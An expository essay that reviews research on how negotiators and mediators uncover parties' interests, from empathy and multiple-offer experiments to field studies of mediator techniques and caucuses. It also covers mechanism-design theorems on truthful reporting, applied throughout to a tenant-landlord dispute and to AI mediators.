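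The researchers told some buyers to take the seller's perspective by considering the seller's thoughts, interests and purposes. They told others to consider the seller's feelings, which they classed as empathy. Perspective-taking buyers reached a deal 76% of the time, empathic buyers 54%, and buyers given neither instruction 39%. Sellers felt that the empathic buyers treated them best. In the job negotiation, 40% of pairs with a perspective-taking recruiter found the best possible deal, compared with 22% with an empathic recruiter and 12% with neither. Empathic recruiters also earned the fewest points, while the candidates facing them earned the most.

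Those percentages make the case for perspective-taking over empathy look stronger than it is. In direct comparisons, the two approaches did not differ statistically significantly in deals reached on the gas station or in joint value in the job negotiation. The researchers suggested that empathy might be more useful in mediation, where people often arrive angry and want to be heard. *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* (Gilin, Maddux and colleagues, 2013) later explored whether the better approach depends on the task. According to Eyal and colleagues, the only experiment in that series that measured accuracy used invented partners and treated the researchers' own judgment of them as the correct answer.

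Perspective-taking can probably improve a negotiation without helping either side guess more accurately what the other wants. Galinsky's buyers could talk with the sellers for up to 50 minutes after reading their instructions, so a buyer who wondered what the seller planned to do next may have simply asked. The researchers note that a deal depended on the buyer getting this information from the seller. In an earlier study with 70 students, the buyer's habit of perspective-taking predicted success, while the seller's made no difference. Another possible explanation, from Eyal and colleagues, is that perspective-taking makes people more willing to cooperate. Under either explanation, imagining the other side's view helps by prompting negotiators to do something else, and it is a poor substitute for asking.

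### Learning from offers

Someone who doesn't trust the other side enough to answer questions may still reveal their priorities by choosing between offers. In the dispute over the flat, the tenant could offer the landlord two packages. In the first, the tenant stays until the end of June and the landlord keeps the deposit. In the second, the tenant leaves on 17 June and gets the whole deposit back. Using the points from the earlier example, each package is worth about 70 to the tenant, but the first is worth 80 to the landlord and the second about 9. The landlord will take the first or start bargaining from it, and the tenant learns that the deposit matters more to the landlord than the date.

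Negotiation teachers call these multiple equivalent simultaneous offers. Bazerman recommends making three that are very different from each other but equally good for the person making them. Even if the other side rejects all three, the response is informative if they dislike some more than others, while a single rejected offer reveals much less. The method can also expose the tenant's own preferences, because a landlord who realizes that the packages are equally good for the tenant can work out how much of the deposit the tenant would trade for an extra day. It shows only which outcomes the landlord prefers, not why.

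Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma*, compared making several equivalent offers at once with making a single package offer in six experiments. They concluded that negotiators who offered a choice both claimed more value for themselves and created more of it. Yao and colleagues describe the effects on joint value as mixed across the experiments, and the clearer effect as anchoring, in which a first offer pulls the final deal towards itself. So there is better evidence that the technique helps negotiators do well for themselves than that it helps them find the best trade, and a neutral mediator has no reason to want one side to do better for itself.

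The evidence is stronger for a simpler habit, bargaining over several issues together. Yao and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that negotiators who made more offers covering several issues reached agreements with higher joint value, even after allowing for how much information they shared openly. Individual studies had variously found a positive relationship, a negative one and none. In further work with senior managers and an experiment, Yao and colleagues found that distrustful negotiators made more of these offers. Those who considered each package as a whole, instead of issue by issue, learned the most from them. An attentive negotiator can compare what someone asked for with what they might have asked for, or notice where they concede and where they refuse to.

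Open exchange of information also has support. Yao and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Kong and colleagues as evidence that trust leads negotiators to share information, which in turn leads to better agreements. It is less certain how well these findings apply across cultures. Brett, Ramirez-Marin and Galoni (2021), in *Negotiation strategy*, analyzed 3,899 negotiations from 76 samples and found that the standard measures of a negotiator's strategy predicted joint value in Western samples but not in East Asian, South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. An adviser, human or artificial, who has learned from this literature that good negotiators ask direct questions may be giving advice that applies only in some cultures.

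### Hiding a shared interest

Reading the other side accurately can also help a negotiator take advantage of them. Suppose the landlord wants the wardrobe and has guessed that the tenant would rather leave it behind. The landlord hides this interest, complains that getting rid of the wardrobe will be a nuisance, and agrees to take it only if the tenant gives up another $100 of the deposit. The tenant has then paid the landlord to take something the landlord already wanted, and may even be grateful.

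O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that participants used this kind of trick in 28% of simulated negotiations. Some misrepresented what they wanted on the shared issue. Others kept quiet when their counterpart made a favorable offer, as the landlord would by silently accepting $100 to take the wardrobe away. Those who used the strategy did well, and their results depended more on how high they aimed than on how accurately they read the other side.

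The fixed-pie assumption makes the trick easier, because a tenant who expects the landlord to oppose everything will find the complaint about the wardrobe natural. The landlord doesn't have to lie outright, either. *Artful Paltering*, by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, describes a third form of deception, using true statements to create a false impression. "The last tenant's furniture cost me a fortune to remove" may be true and still mislead the tenant. A researcher who knows the landlord's points can detect all three forms, but the tenant has only the landlord's words and behavior to go on.

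### What an outsider could add

An outsider has the advantage of being neutral. In *They saw a negotiation*, Thompson showed a negotiation to observers, some of whom identified with one of the parties. The neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests. In a second experiment, greater involvement in the task made partisan observers less accurate and neutral ones more accurate, and a third experiment replicated this. So a mediator who pays close attention has a good chance of seeing what the parties have missed, even with no more information than they have. A mediator who can also question each side in private has an advantage those observers lacked.

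A mediator can also help when people judge a proposal by who made it. Bazerman describes an experiment by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger, who asked people to judge an arms-reduction proposal. When the interviewer correctly attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favored the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan, 27% thought it favored the Soviet side. Similarly, a landlord may distrust a good trade because the tenant proposed it, and might judge it more fairly if it came from a mediator, unless the landlord thinks the mediator is on the tenant's side.

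A neutral mediator can still misread the parties. Mediators can make the fixed-pie assumption themselves, and language models sometimes do too. They may also be as confident in a guess as in something a party has told them, like the couples in the experiment by Eyal and colleagues, so they would do well to record which is which. A party who would feign reluctance about a wardrobe to the other side has much the same reason to feign it to the mediator.

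The game theorist Howard Raiffa suggested making honesty less risky by bringing in a third party after the negotiators have reached a deal. As Bazerman explains the proposal, the third party looks for an agreement that both sides would like better, and either side can veto it and keep the original. The tenant and the landlord could then reveal more about what they want without risking the existing deal. Each could still try to get most of the improvement by pretending that the new agreement was hardly better than the old one.

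## What do human mediators do to bring out interests, and does it work?

Mediators have a few standard techniques for finding the reason behind a demand, and the dispute over the flat can illustrate each one. A mediator usually starts with open questions, which a party can't answer with a yes, a no or a date. A tenant asked "What do the next two months look like for you?" may mention the builder, but one asked "Do you have to stay until 30 June?" will probably just say yes.

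The mediator then reflects back what the party said, often adding the feeling that seemed to go with it: "So the new place isn't ready, and you're worried about where the children will sleep in between." This lets the tenant correct the mediator's reading on the spot, but it leaves out the second check a week later.

Reframing turns a demand or an accusation into a concern the other side could address. If the landlord says the tenant won't see a cent of the deposit, the mediator might reply, "You want to be sure you don't end up paying for the repairs." This is riskier than reflecting because the mediator has added a guess about the landlord's motive. The landlord may be angry about months of late rent but agree anyway because repairs sound more respectable.

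Asking "why?" can sound like a challenge, so a mediator may instead ask what the demand would achieve: "Suppose you get the keys on 31 May. What happens on 1 June?" If the landlord answers that the decorators are coming on 20 June, the May deadline is more flexible than it seemed.

In a private caucus, the mediator can ask a party for information it won't share in front of the other side: "Is there anything it would help me to know that you don't want me to pass on?" The party may still hold back or mislead.

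The mediator can also ask the tenant to choose between hypothetical packages: "Would you rather stay until the end of June and lose the deposit, or leave on the 17th with all of it?" The answer shows how the tenant weighs the move-out date against the deposit, just as a choice between two real offers would. The tenant concedes nothing by choosing, because nobody has offered either deal.

Mediators also ask the parties to propose solutions ("What would you suggest?"). Strictly speaking, this is a way to find agreements rather than interests, but researchers have studied it more closely than questions about reasons.

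### How often mediators ask about reasons

Two 2016 studies from Maryland's Administrative Office of the Courts, both designed and analyzed by the mediation researcher Lorig Charkoudian, counted the kinds of statements mediators made. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* covers 116 cases, mostly contract disputes, that the parties tried to settle at the courthouse before their trial, some in settlement conferences rather than mediations. *What Works in Child Access Mediation* covers 134 disputes between parents over custody and visits. Observers, trained until they agreed with each other at least 80% of the time, sat in on the sessions and sorted the mediators' statements into categories.

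| What the mediator did | Share of statements, small claims | Share of statements, custody |
|---|---|---|
| Named the goal or value behind a position | 1% | 2% |
| Talked about a party's feelings | 3% | 4% |
| Asked an open question about the situation | 5% | 5% |
| Asked a factual or yes/no question | 9% | 13% |
| Asked the parties for solutions | 9% | 11% |
| Proposed a solution of the mediator's own | 6% | 6% |
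| Gave an opinion | 14% | 14% |

Mediators named an interest in only one or two of every hundred statements, although much mediation teaching centers on this skill. They gave opinions at least seven times as often, but the observers defined opinions broadly to include personal stories and praise for both sides. The low figure doesn't prove that mediators ignored interests, because some of their open questions were attempts to find the interest behind a position, and one well-aimed question can be enough. In some sessions, though, the observers recorded no attempt to name a party's goal or value.

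Mediators themselves may not notice this. The psychologist Kenneth Kressel concluded from three in-depth studies that mediators rely on tacit habits that often differ strikingly from what they believe they are doing. Lande, in *Promoting Better Dispute Decision-Making with an AI Tool Built on RPS Theory*, builds on this conclusion and adds evidence from 32 real negotiations between lawyers. Some matched the textbook picture of positional or interest-based bargaining, but many did not. In 11 of them, the lawyers at least partly followed a third approach, in which they talked until they reached a reasonable result based on what a court would probably do or what similar cases usually settled for, without trading offers or analyzing interests. A mediator who asks such lawyers what their clients really want may be the first to raise the subject.

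### Getting to a settlement

In an earlier study, *The Settlement-Orientation vs. the Problem-Solving Style in Custody Mediation*, Kressel, Frontera and colleagues (1994) distinguished mediators who concentrated on getting a deal from those who tried to find out what was driving the conflict. The settlement-oriented style was more common, but the problem-solving style appeared to lead to more frequent and more durable settlements, and parents thought better of mediation afterward. The researchers studied cases intensively and had mediators explain their decisions, a method better suited to discovering styles than to measuring their effects.

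The Maryland studies tried to measure effects statistically. Charkoudian grouped techniques that mediators tended to use together. "Reflecting" mainly meant naming emotions and interests. "Eliciting" meant asking the parties for solutions, summarizing their ideas and checking how they felt about them. Charkoudian then compared cases, controlling for factors such as the parties' attitudes beforehand, their behavior in the session and whether anyone had ever called the police.

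Eliciting was associated with more agreements in both studies. Sessions that scored one point higher on eliciting had about five times the odds of agreement in custody cases and more than three times the odds in small claims. (Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about one, so one point is the difference between an average session and one with clearly more eliciting.) Sessions that scored one point higher on reflecting had roughly half the odds of agreement in custody cases, but there was no significant difference in small claims.

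Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers counted, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear against the idea that finding interests leads to agreement. In the small-claims study, the category that contributes most to the eliciting score is summarizing solutions, which includes summarizing agreements the parties have already made and even handing them a written agreement. A case that settles will therefore tend to score higher on eliciting because it settled. Settling can also lower the reflecting score, because the scores are based on shares of everything the mediator said. A session that moves on to drafting terms will show a smaller share of reflecting, even if the mediator did a lot of it earlier.

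When the custody study tested the two groups of techniques together, reflecting weakened the effect of eliciting. But a session that scored one point higher on both still had about 1.6 times the odds of agreement. This fits the common-sense view that a mediator has to understand the parties and then help them decide.

A mediator's success on the day can also be a poor guide to how the case ends. In the custody study, 48% of cases reached full agreement in mediation, but 83% of cases with a known final result ended in a full consent order, in which the court adopts terms the parents have accepted. Some parents who left mediation without a deal evidently made one later. Reflecting had no significant effect on whether a case ended in a full consent order.

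An American Bar Association task force reviewed 47 studies of mediation in civil, family, labor, community and other disputes (Wissler, 2017, *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*). It found no technique with consistent effects. For most combinations of technique and outcome, at least as many studies found no effect as found one.

Asking parties for their own solutions generally increased settlement, and no study reported harm from it. Paying more attention to emotions, relationships and the sources of a conflict generally increased settlement or made no difference, though Wissler concludes that it can also reduce settlement. Summarizing and reframing had mixed results, and some studies linked them to fewer settlements. Pressing the parties sometimes produced more settlements, but in nearly every study it worsened or did not change their opinion of the mediator, the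 process or each other.

A few of the studies measured "joint goal achievement", meaning how far an agreement met both parties' goals. Of the outcomes in the review, it is the closest to joint value, and it should rise if a mediator has helped the parties find a good trade. It was higher when mediators asked for the parties' ideas and lower when they applied pressure. But mediators may press hardest when the parties are already stuck. Zubek and colleagues, who found the link with pressure in community mediation, thought stubborn parties had caused both the pressure and the poor results.

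Almost none of this research isolates the effect of a single technique. To find out whether reframing works, researchers would need to assign it to some disputes at random and withhold it from others, while the mediator did everything else the same way. Mediators can't follow a script like that and still respond to what people tell them. Only five of the 47 studies used simulated disputes, which give researchers more control but lack the fear, money and history of real ones. Wissler adds that studies used the same name for quite different techniques and rarely reported effect sizes. The review gave every study equal weight, so we can't learn much about how much a technique helps by counting the studies for and against it.

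### After the session

If a mediator has found the parties' interests, the agreement should look tailored to those parties. The custody study measured this roughly by having a family lawyer score 76 agreements from zero to seven, with credit for things such as using the children's names, covering holidays beyond the standard list and dealing with topics other than basic custody. The average score was only 2.4. Reflecting was the only group of techniques linked to more personalized agreements, and the link was strong.

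That is probably the best evidence in these studies that naming interests affects the content of a deal, but mediators who listen carefully may also write carefully, which could also explain it. Using a parent's name in every clause is a sign of attention, but it doesn't show that the schedule suits the family.

The researchers also telephoned participants months later. In custody cases, reflecting was associated with greater improvement in parents' sense that they could raise concerns and work as a team, and in their commitment to putting the children's needs first. These findings are encouraging but tentative. The researchers tested five features of the mediator's approach against seven outcomes, and only these two of the 35 results were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. They also reached only 117 of the original 270 parents.

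People who settled felt better immediately afterwards. For instance, they were more likely to say that they had listened to each other, and in small claims they were more satisfied with the outcome. But in the follow-up interviews months later, reaching an agreement had no significant effect on any of the attitudes or experiences that participants reported in either study.

In small claims cases, mediators who offered more opinions and solutions of their own had no measurable effect on how participants felt that day. About four months later, however, participants in those cases were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to say that it was working. One plausible explanation is that they accepted proposals that sounded sensible at the courthouse, then found that these didn't solve the problem. But the researchers reached only 114 of 269 participants for the follow-up, and people who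 had felt heard by the mediator were more likely to respond.

Compliance is easier to check because courts keep records. In *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter compared small-claims litigants who used mediation or a settlement conference with others who went straight to trial. Cases that settled were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year. Among cases in the small-claims study, a one-point rise in eliciting cut the odds of such a return by about two-thirds. This result is less likely to be an effect of the counting, because the analysis controlled for whether the parties had reached an agreement.

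In a study of custody cases, mediators who directed the conversation more had more cases in which a parent later filed a hostile motion. Directing the conversation included enforcing rules of behavior, explaining one parent's position to the other and taking a side. Explaining positions is a normal part of a mediator's job, and the study can't separate its effect from that of taking sides.

The mediator's race and recent caseload mattered as well as technique. Small-claims participants were more likely to say that they and the other side had understood each other when at least one mediator was of their own race. They were less likely to say so when the mediator had handled more cases in the past year, though busier mediators also had fewer cases return for enforcement. Experience may make mediators better at writing agreements that last but less patient with the discussion beforehand.

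### What a caucus costs

Mediators who favor caucuses argue that people are more candid in private. Gary Welton, Dean Pruitt and Neil McGillicuddy published an early study of caucusing in community mediation in 1988, and Welton and colleagues published another in 1992. In the later study, according to Wissler, mediators were more likely to caucus in difficult cases, and parties expressed more hostility in private than in front of each other. The mediator may learn something useful from this, such as how angry someone still is about the unanswered letters about damp. But the mediator also hears an account of the other party, who isn't there to dispute it.

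The field evidence that caucuses uncover interests is weaker than their reputation suggests. Caucuses should lead to better agreements if they bring out interests that parties would otherwise hide, but after allowing for how difficult each case was at the start, Welton and colleagues found that caucusing had no effect on settlement, joint goal achievement or satisfaction with the outcome. In Maryland, more time in caucus did not make participants any more likely to say that the underlying issues had come out or that they had become clearer about what they wanted. Parties could still have told the mediator things in confidence that never came up in the joint session.

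The drawbacks of caucusing are easier to see, especially in small claims. The more of the session people spent in caucus, the more likely they were to say the mediator had controlled the decisions, pressed them to agree and kept important topics out. They were also less satisfied and felt more powerless. Each additional tenth of the session spent in caucus raised the odds of a return to court for enforcement by almost 80%.

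Parents in custody cases who spent more time in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and did not take sides. But they also became more hopeless about the situation and less confident that they could work with the other parent. The researchers suggest that caucusing increases parents' faith in the mediator but reduces their faith in each other, which is a problem for two people who still have to raise a child together. None of these effects was detectable six months later.

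Caucuses took up only 8% of the average small-claims session and 2% of the average custody session, so these results must come from a fairly small number of sessions. The analysis controlled for hostility and past calls to the police, but a mediator who separates two people may have noticed something the questionnaires didn't measure.

The results also vary by setting. Two studies of labor disputes found more settlements when mediators met the sides separately as well as together, and a third found this only in the responses of union negotiators. Professional negotiators may expect private meetings, and they don't have to live together or raise a child together afterwards. In a simulated divorce, the mediators whom the role-playing parties ranked highest spent more of their time in private meetings than those ranked lowest, but they also used their joint sessions better.

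What the mediator does with the private time seems to matter a good deal. Roderick Swaab and Jeanne Brett (2007) studied labor and family disputes and distinguished caucuses meant to build trust from caucuses meant to get a party to accept a proposal. They also separated meetings held before the mediation from those held during it. Wissler sets out their results:

| Type of caucus | Effect on settlement | Effect on conflict afterwards |
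|---|---|---|
| Before mediation, to build trust | More settlements | Less conflict |
| Before mediation, to sell a proposal | No overall effect | More conflict over goals |
| During mediation, to build trust | No effect | More conflict in the relationship |
| During mediation, to sell a proposal | No effect | More conflict of both kinds |

The second row combines opposite results, since promoting proposals beforehand led to more settlements in family disputes but fewer in labor disputes. A later study of employment disputes by Swaab confirmed that early meetings worked when mediators used them to build a relationship, and found that using them to promote proposals reduced settlement. In both studies, the mediators rated how much conflict remained, and a mediator who had worked to win people's trust might be inclined to see less conflict.

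Still, the most useful finding about private meetings is that a mediator should probably hold them early and use them to get to know the party. But in the survey by Wissler and Art Hinshaw, a third of mediators in civil cases and most of those in family cases held no substantive talks before the session. These mediators have to build trust and find out what people want in front of both sides, or meet privately partway through, when it appears to do the least good.

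### Do mediators read the parties correctly?

The researchers in these field studies recorded whether the case settled, what people thought of the process and whether anyone went back to court. They could have missed a mediator misreading the parties, because none of those outcomes requires the mediator to have been right about anyone's interests. The tenant and the landlord might settle because they are tired, or because the mediator's mistaken theory happened to suggest a date both could accept.

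The Maryland researchers asked participants whether the mediator had understood what they were expressing. The average answer was 4.1 out of 5 in small claims and 4.2 in custody cases. But people can feel understood by someone who has misunderstood them, and among the couples Eyal and colleagues studied, confidence had little to do with accuracy. Because nearly everyone gave a high score, the question is also little help in distinguishing perceptive mediators from merely pleasant ones. Asking mediators to rate their own accuracy would probably be no better, since Kressel found that they don't know their own habits well.

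Bergen and Kraus directly measured how well mediators infer preferences, which few studies have done. In their first experiment, 18 students in the roommate dispute each talked to a professional mediator for eight to ten minutes. The researchers compared the mediators' estimates of the students' preferences with the students' own reports. The root mean square error, which penalizes large misses more than small ones, was 0.95. Students rated the importance of each issue from one to five, so if the error is in those units, the mediators were typically off by about one point. The AI system in the same experiment had an error of 0.61.

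An error of one point on a five-point scale is unimpressive, because one point can separate an issue that someone would trade away from one they would fight over. How poor the result is depends on how much the students' ratings differed. If they typically varied by about a point, a mediator could have done as well without listening, by guessing the average rating for everyone.

This is a weak baseline for judging AI mediators. The students described preferences for an imagined flat, had little reason to conceal anything and spoke for less time than many mediators spend on introductions. The measure also covers their stated priorities rather than their reasons. A mediator could predict that a student cared a lot about quiet hours without knowing whether the reason was exams, a night job or a dislike of one roommate's music.

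Researchers could collect better data without assigning techniques at random. Before a session, each party would privately write down what they wanted, why they wanted it, and what they would give up for it. Afterwards, the mediator would write the same account for each party, and the parties would rate its accuracy that day and again a few weeks later. The results would show how often experienced mediators correctly identify a party's reasons, and how often they correctly rank what the party wants but miss the reasons.

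## Why would anyone tell a mediator the truth?

The students in Bergen and Kraus's experiment lost nothing by being honest about an imaginary flat, but a real tenant might. Suppose a mediator asks a tenant and a landlord to each divide 100 points between the date and the deposit in private. The mediator gives each issue to whoever put more points on it, then moves part of the deposit from one side to the other until their scores are equal. If both are honest, the tenant gets the date and 9% of the deposit, and each side scores about 73. If the tenant instead claims to put only 55 points on the date and 45 on the deposit, the tenant still gets the date but appears to score lower, so the mediator hands over 20% of the deposit to equalize the scores. By the tenant's real priorities, this deal is worth 76 points, while the landlord, who told the truth, gets 64.

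The tenant lied because they foresaw what the mediator would do with the answer. The mediator understood everything the tenant said. A warmer manner and sharper questions might have drawn out a longer answer, but they wouldn't have changed what the tenant gained by lying.

### When honesty pays

Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if each party does best by telling the truth when it expects the other to do the same. The mediator's rule for evening up the scores is not incentive-compatible.

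Suppose, in a simpler dispute, that the parties have settled the deposit and only have to decide whether the tenant will pay the landlord to stay through June. Staying is worth between $0 and $1,000 to the tenant, and letting the tenant stay costs the landlord an amount in the same range. Each knows their own figure but considers every figure in the range equally likely for the other. The mediator asks both for their figures and, if the tenant reports the higher one, sets the price halfway between them.

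The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own. The tenant names two-thirds of the true value plus $83, and the landlord names two-thirds of the true cost plus $250. If June is worth $900 to the tenant and costs the landlord $300, they name $683 and $450, and the price is $567. But if June is worth $600 and costs $450, they name $483 and $550, and the mediator ends the talks without a deal, although a deal would have left them $150 better off in total.

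A mediator can get the parties to tell the truth by exaggerating on their behalf. Each party reports its real figure in confidence, and the mediator converts it into the figure that party would have named in the original game, then applies the halfway rule. Lying no longer helps, because it would only make the mediator name a different figure, and the one it would have named was already the party's best reply. Under the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure can be matched by a procedure in which the parties report honestly and get the same results.

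The results are the same, including the failed deal. The principle is mainly useful for proofs, because a theorist can find the limits of every possible procedure, however many caucuses or clever questions it involves, by examining only the procedures in which honesty is a best reply.

### The price of June

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used this shortcut to prove a limit on bargaining. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible thing to trade, under these conditions:

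- Each side knows its own valuation, and the two valuations are independent.
- Every value within each side's range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal makes sense.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, and how much they value the thing does not depend on how much money they have.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidizes it.
- Either side can refuse to take part if, knowing its own valuation, it expects to lose.

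Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.

The tenant would have no reason to understate the value of June if the mediator charged the lowest figure that would still have secured the month, which is the landlord's cost. The tenant's report would then affect whether there was a deal but not the price. By the same reasoning, the landlord should receive the highest figure the landlord could have named without losing the deal, which is the tenant's value. If the tenant's value is $900 and the landlord's cost is $300, the tenant pays $300, the landlord receives $900, and the mediator has to supply the missing $600. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer scheme avoids a shortfall. In this example, the smallest subsidy that would work averages $167, which equals the parties' entire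 average gain from trading.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals have to fail. To find out how many, let *g* be the gap, in thousands of dollars, between the tenant's value and the landlord's cost. The probability density of a positive gap is 1 − *g*, so small gaps are more likely than large ones. If every worthwhile deal went through, the expected gain would be the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

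Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, without a subsidy, the average gap among completed deals must be at least 1/2. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average would be only 1/3. Dropping the deals with the smallest gaps raises the average while giving up the least gain. If the parties trade only when the gap is at least *t*, the average gap among their deals is *t* + (1 − *t*)/3, which equals 1/2 when *t* is 1/4. The expected gain is then the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64, or about $141.

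The halfway rule already does this well, because in equilibrium it produces a deal whenever the gap is at least $250. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Rule | Chance of a deal | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever June is worth more than it costs (impossible without a subsidy) | 50% | $167 |
| Trade when the gap is at least $250 (the best possible) | 28% | $141 |
| Fixed price of $500, take it or leave it | 25% | $125 |
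| Rule that earns a broker the most profit | 12.5% | $83, half of it for the broker |

The best possible rule loses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gains, because the deals it loses are small. A sensible fixed price also does fairly well, and is a reasonable choice for a mediator who has good reason to doubt both parties. Neither side can influence the price, so neither has a reason to lie, and the mediator doesn't need to learn anyone's valuation. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can capture at least half the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

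These figures depend on the uniform distributions, and the theorem holds only under certain conditions. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that fully efficient trade can be possible when people's valuations depend on their wealth. The theorem also assumes that people can walk away. Earlier economists had found efficient procedures that needed no subsidy but left some people expecting to lose by taking part, and a mediator can't use those because mediation is voluntary. Finally, the theorem covers only one object, whereas the original dispute over the flat had two issues. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) studies the harder case of two people negotiating over two assets.

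### Information the parties don't control

The result doesn't depend on how perceptive the mediator is. The proof covers every procedure whose outcome depends on what the parties choose to say and do, including a conversation with an AI system that reads hesitation and word choice perfectly. If hesitating costs the tenant money, a tenant who understands this will stop hesitating or have another AI system write the messages. People who don't understand it may keep revealing what they want, so a perceptive system could work well for a time, but to the disadvantage of its least wary users.

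A more perceptive AI avoids the limit only if it has information that the parties don't control. Suppose it checks the builder's schedule, local hotel prices and the decorators' booking, and concludes that June is worth at least $700 to the tenant and costs the landlord at most $500. The ranges no longer overlap, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a price of $600 suits both sides whatever they say. But this works only if the parties can't tamper with the evidence, and a tenant who is asked for the builder's emails can leave some out.

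A mediator can also get around the limit if the parties don't yet know their own valuations. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who fixes a price, then meets each side in private and helps it discover its valuation gradually, starting from the extremes. Suppose the price of June is $500, and so far each side knows only that its figure is between $100 and $900. If the tenant learns that June is worth $900 to them, they stop the process and buy, which makes sense because the landlord's cost must be lower. If the tenant instead learns that June is worth $100, they stop and decline, which is also right. Each party waits until it knows its figure, then makes the choice it prefers, and the mediator never has to learn the figure.

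This fits the idea that people partly construct their preferences during a negotiation, and gives a mediator a reason to help with fact-finding before asking for numbers. But the mediator in the model controls exactly how fast people learn about their own affairs. Gottardi and Mezzetti show that the result can still hold when people start with some private knowledge, though a real tenant may have looked up every hotel price before the mediator arrives.

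### A mediator who blurs what it learns

A mediator with no outside information and no power to impose a deal can still help by being careful about what it passes on. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two sides that may fight over something valuable. Each side is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. In a laboratory version of the model, there are 100 points to divide, but fighting destroys 30. A strong side that fights a weak one takes the remaining 70, and two equally matched sides that fight get 35 each.

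Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent expects 52.5 points from a fight, so it will refuse an even split. The mediator asks each side in private how strong it is, then follows a rule that both sides know:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favor of the strong side five times out of eight, otherwise 50–50 |
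| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, otherwise quits, and they fight |

A strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell what its opponent reported. Given how often each situation arises, it should believe that the opponent is weak with probability 3/7 and strong with probability 4/7. Fighting is worth 70 against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one, so its expected value is 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50. Accepting the proposal is also worth 50, so the strong side has no reason to refuse. If it knew that the opponent was weak, it would fight, because fighting would be worth 70.

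A weak side that admits its weakness expects 43.75 points. If it claims to be strong, it gets more from weak opponents but risks a fight it would lose against strong ones. It still expects 43.75 points, so it has no reason to lie. If both sides are honest and accept every proposal, they avoid a fight 87.5% of the time. A mediator who never blurred the reports could avoid a fight at most 80% of the time.

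Hörner and colleagues proved that such a mediator prevents as many fights as an arbitrator who could impose the settlement. They also found that blurring makes peace more likely than simple forms of direct talks do, when the damage from fighting and the proportion of strong sides fall within certain ranges. A weak side risks less by being candid with the mediator than with its opponent, because the opponent won't always find out.

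The mediator also has to be willing to quit. When both sides say they are strong, each would accept an even split, and walking out wastes 30 points. But if the mediator never walked out, a weak side could expect 56.25 points by claiming to be strong, so weak sides would lie. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, objects to models of this kind because a mediator who wants peace will not deliberately let a fight happen. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to quitting. Software could commit more easily than a person by following a published rule, but a company that advertises its settlement rate would be tempted to change the rule.

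### When a go-between adds nothing

In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) reached a much less encouraging conclusion. In their simplest example, two countries dispute a territory, and each would have an even chance of winning a war. War would cost the first country 10% of the territory's value. It would cost the second either 10% or 50%, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which. The first could demand 60% of the territory without risking war. But it does better on average by demanding all of it, which leads to war half the time because the second country will accept only if its costs are high.

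The second country wants to convince the first that its costs are low, even if they aren't, because it would then keep 40% of the territory. It has the same reason to mislead a mediator who might pass the information on. If the mediator passes nothing on, the country can safely tell the truth, but the first country learns nothing and makes the same demand. Fey and Ramsay proved that in a broad class of disputes, where each side's secret concerns only its own costs or resolve, a mediator who relies on what the parties say can't achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking directly. Holding more meetings or choosing a mediator with a different bias doesn't change this.

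The results differ because the models involve different kinds of secrets. In the model by Hörner and colleagues, a strong side's decision to fight depends on how strong its opponent is, so keeping it unsure of that strength can keep it negotiating. The first country's prospects in a war don't depend on the second country's costs, so a mediator gains nothing by blurring information about those costs. In the dispute over the flat, photographs of the damage are like strength, because they affect what both sides can expect in court. How badly the tenant needs June is more like a private cost. Interests are often like private costs, so confidentiality alone may not be enough to bring them out.

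But the theorem doesn't rule out that ordinary mediation can help. It covers disputes in which the parties' interests directly conflict, and Fey and Ramsay note that mediated communication can help in games where the parties need to coordinate. A tenant and a landlord who could both gain from a trade have something to coordinate on. The theorem also compares mediation with the best possible result of direct talks, which people rarely reach when they are shouting at each other.

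As evidence, Fey and Ramsay cite work by the political scientist Burcu Savun, who measured mediators' access to independent information by their diplomatic, trade and alliance ties with the countries in conflict. The predicted chance of success was 1.4% for mediators with no such information and 39.7% for those with a lot. But allies and trading partners also have more leverage, so information may not explain the whole difference. In an experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 212 students played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board did not improve the players' payoffs. They did make agreement more likely, which fits the theorem less well.

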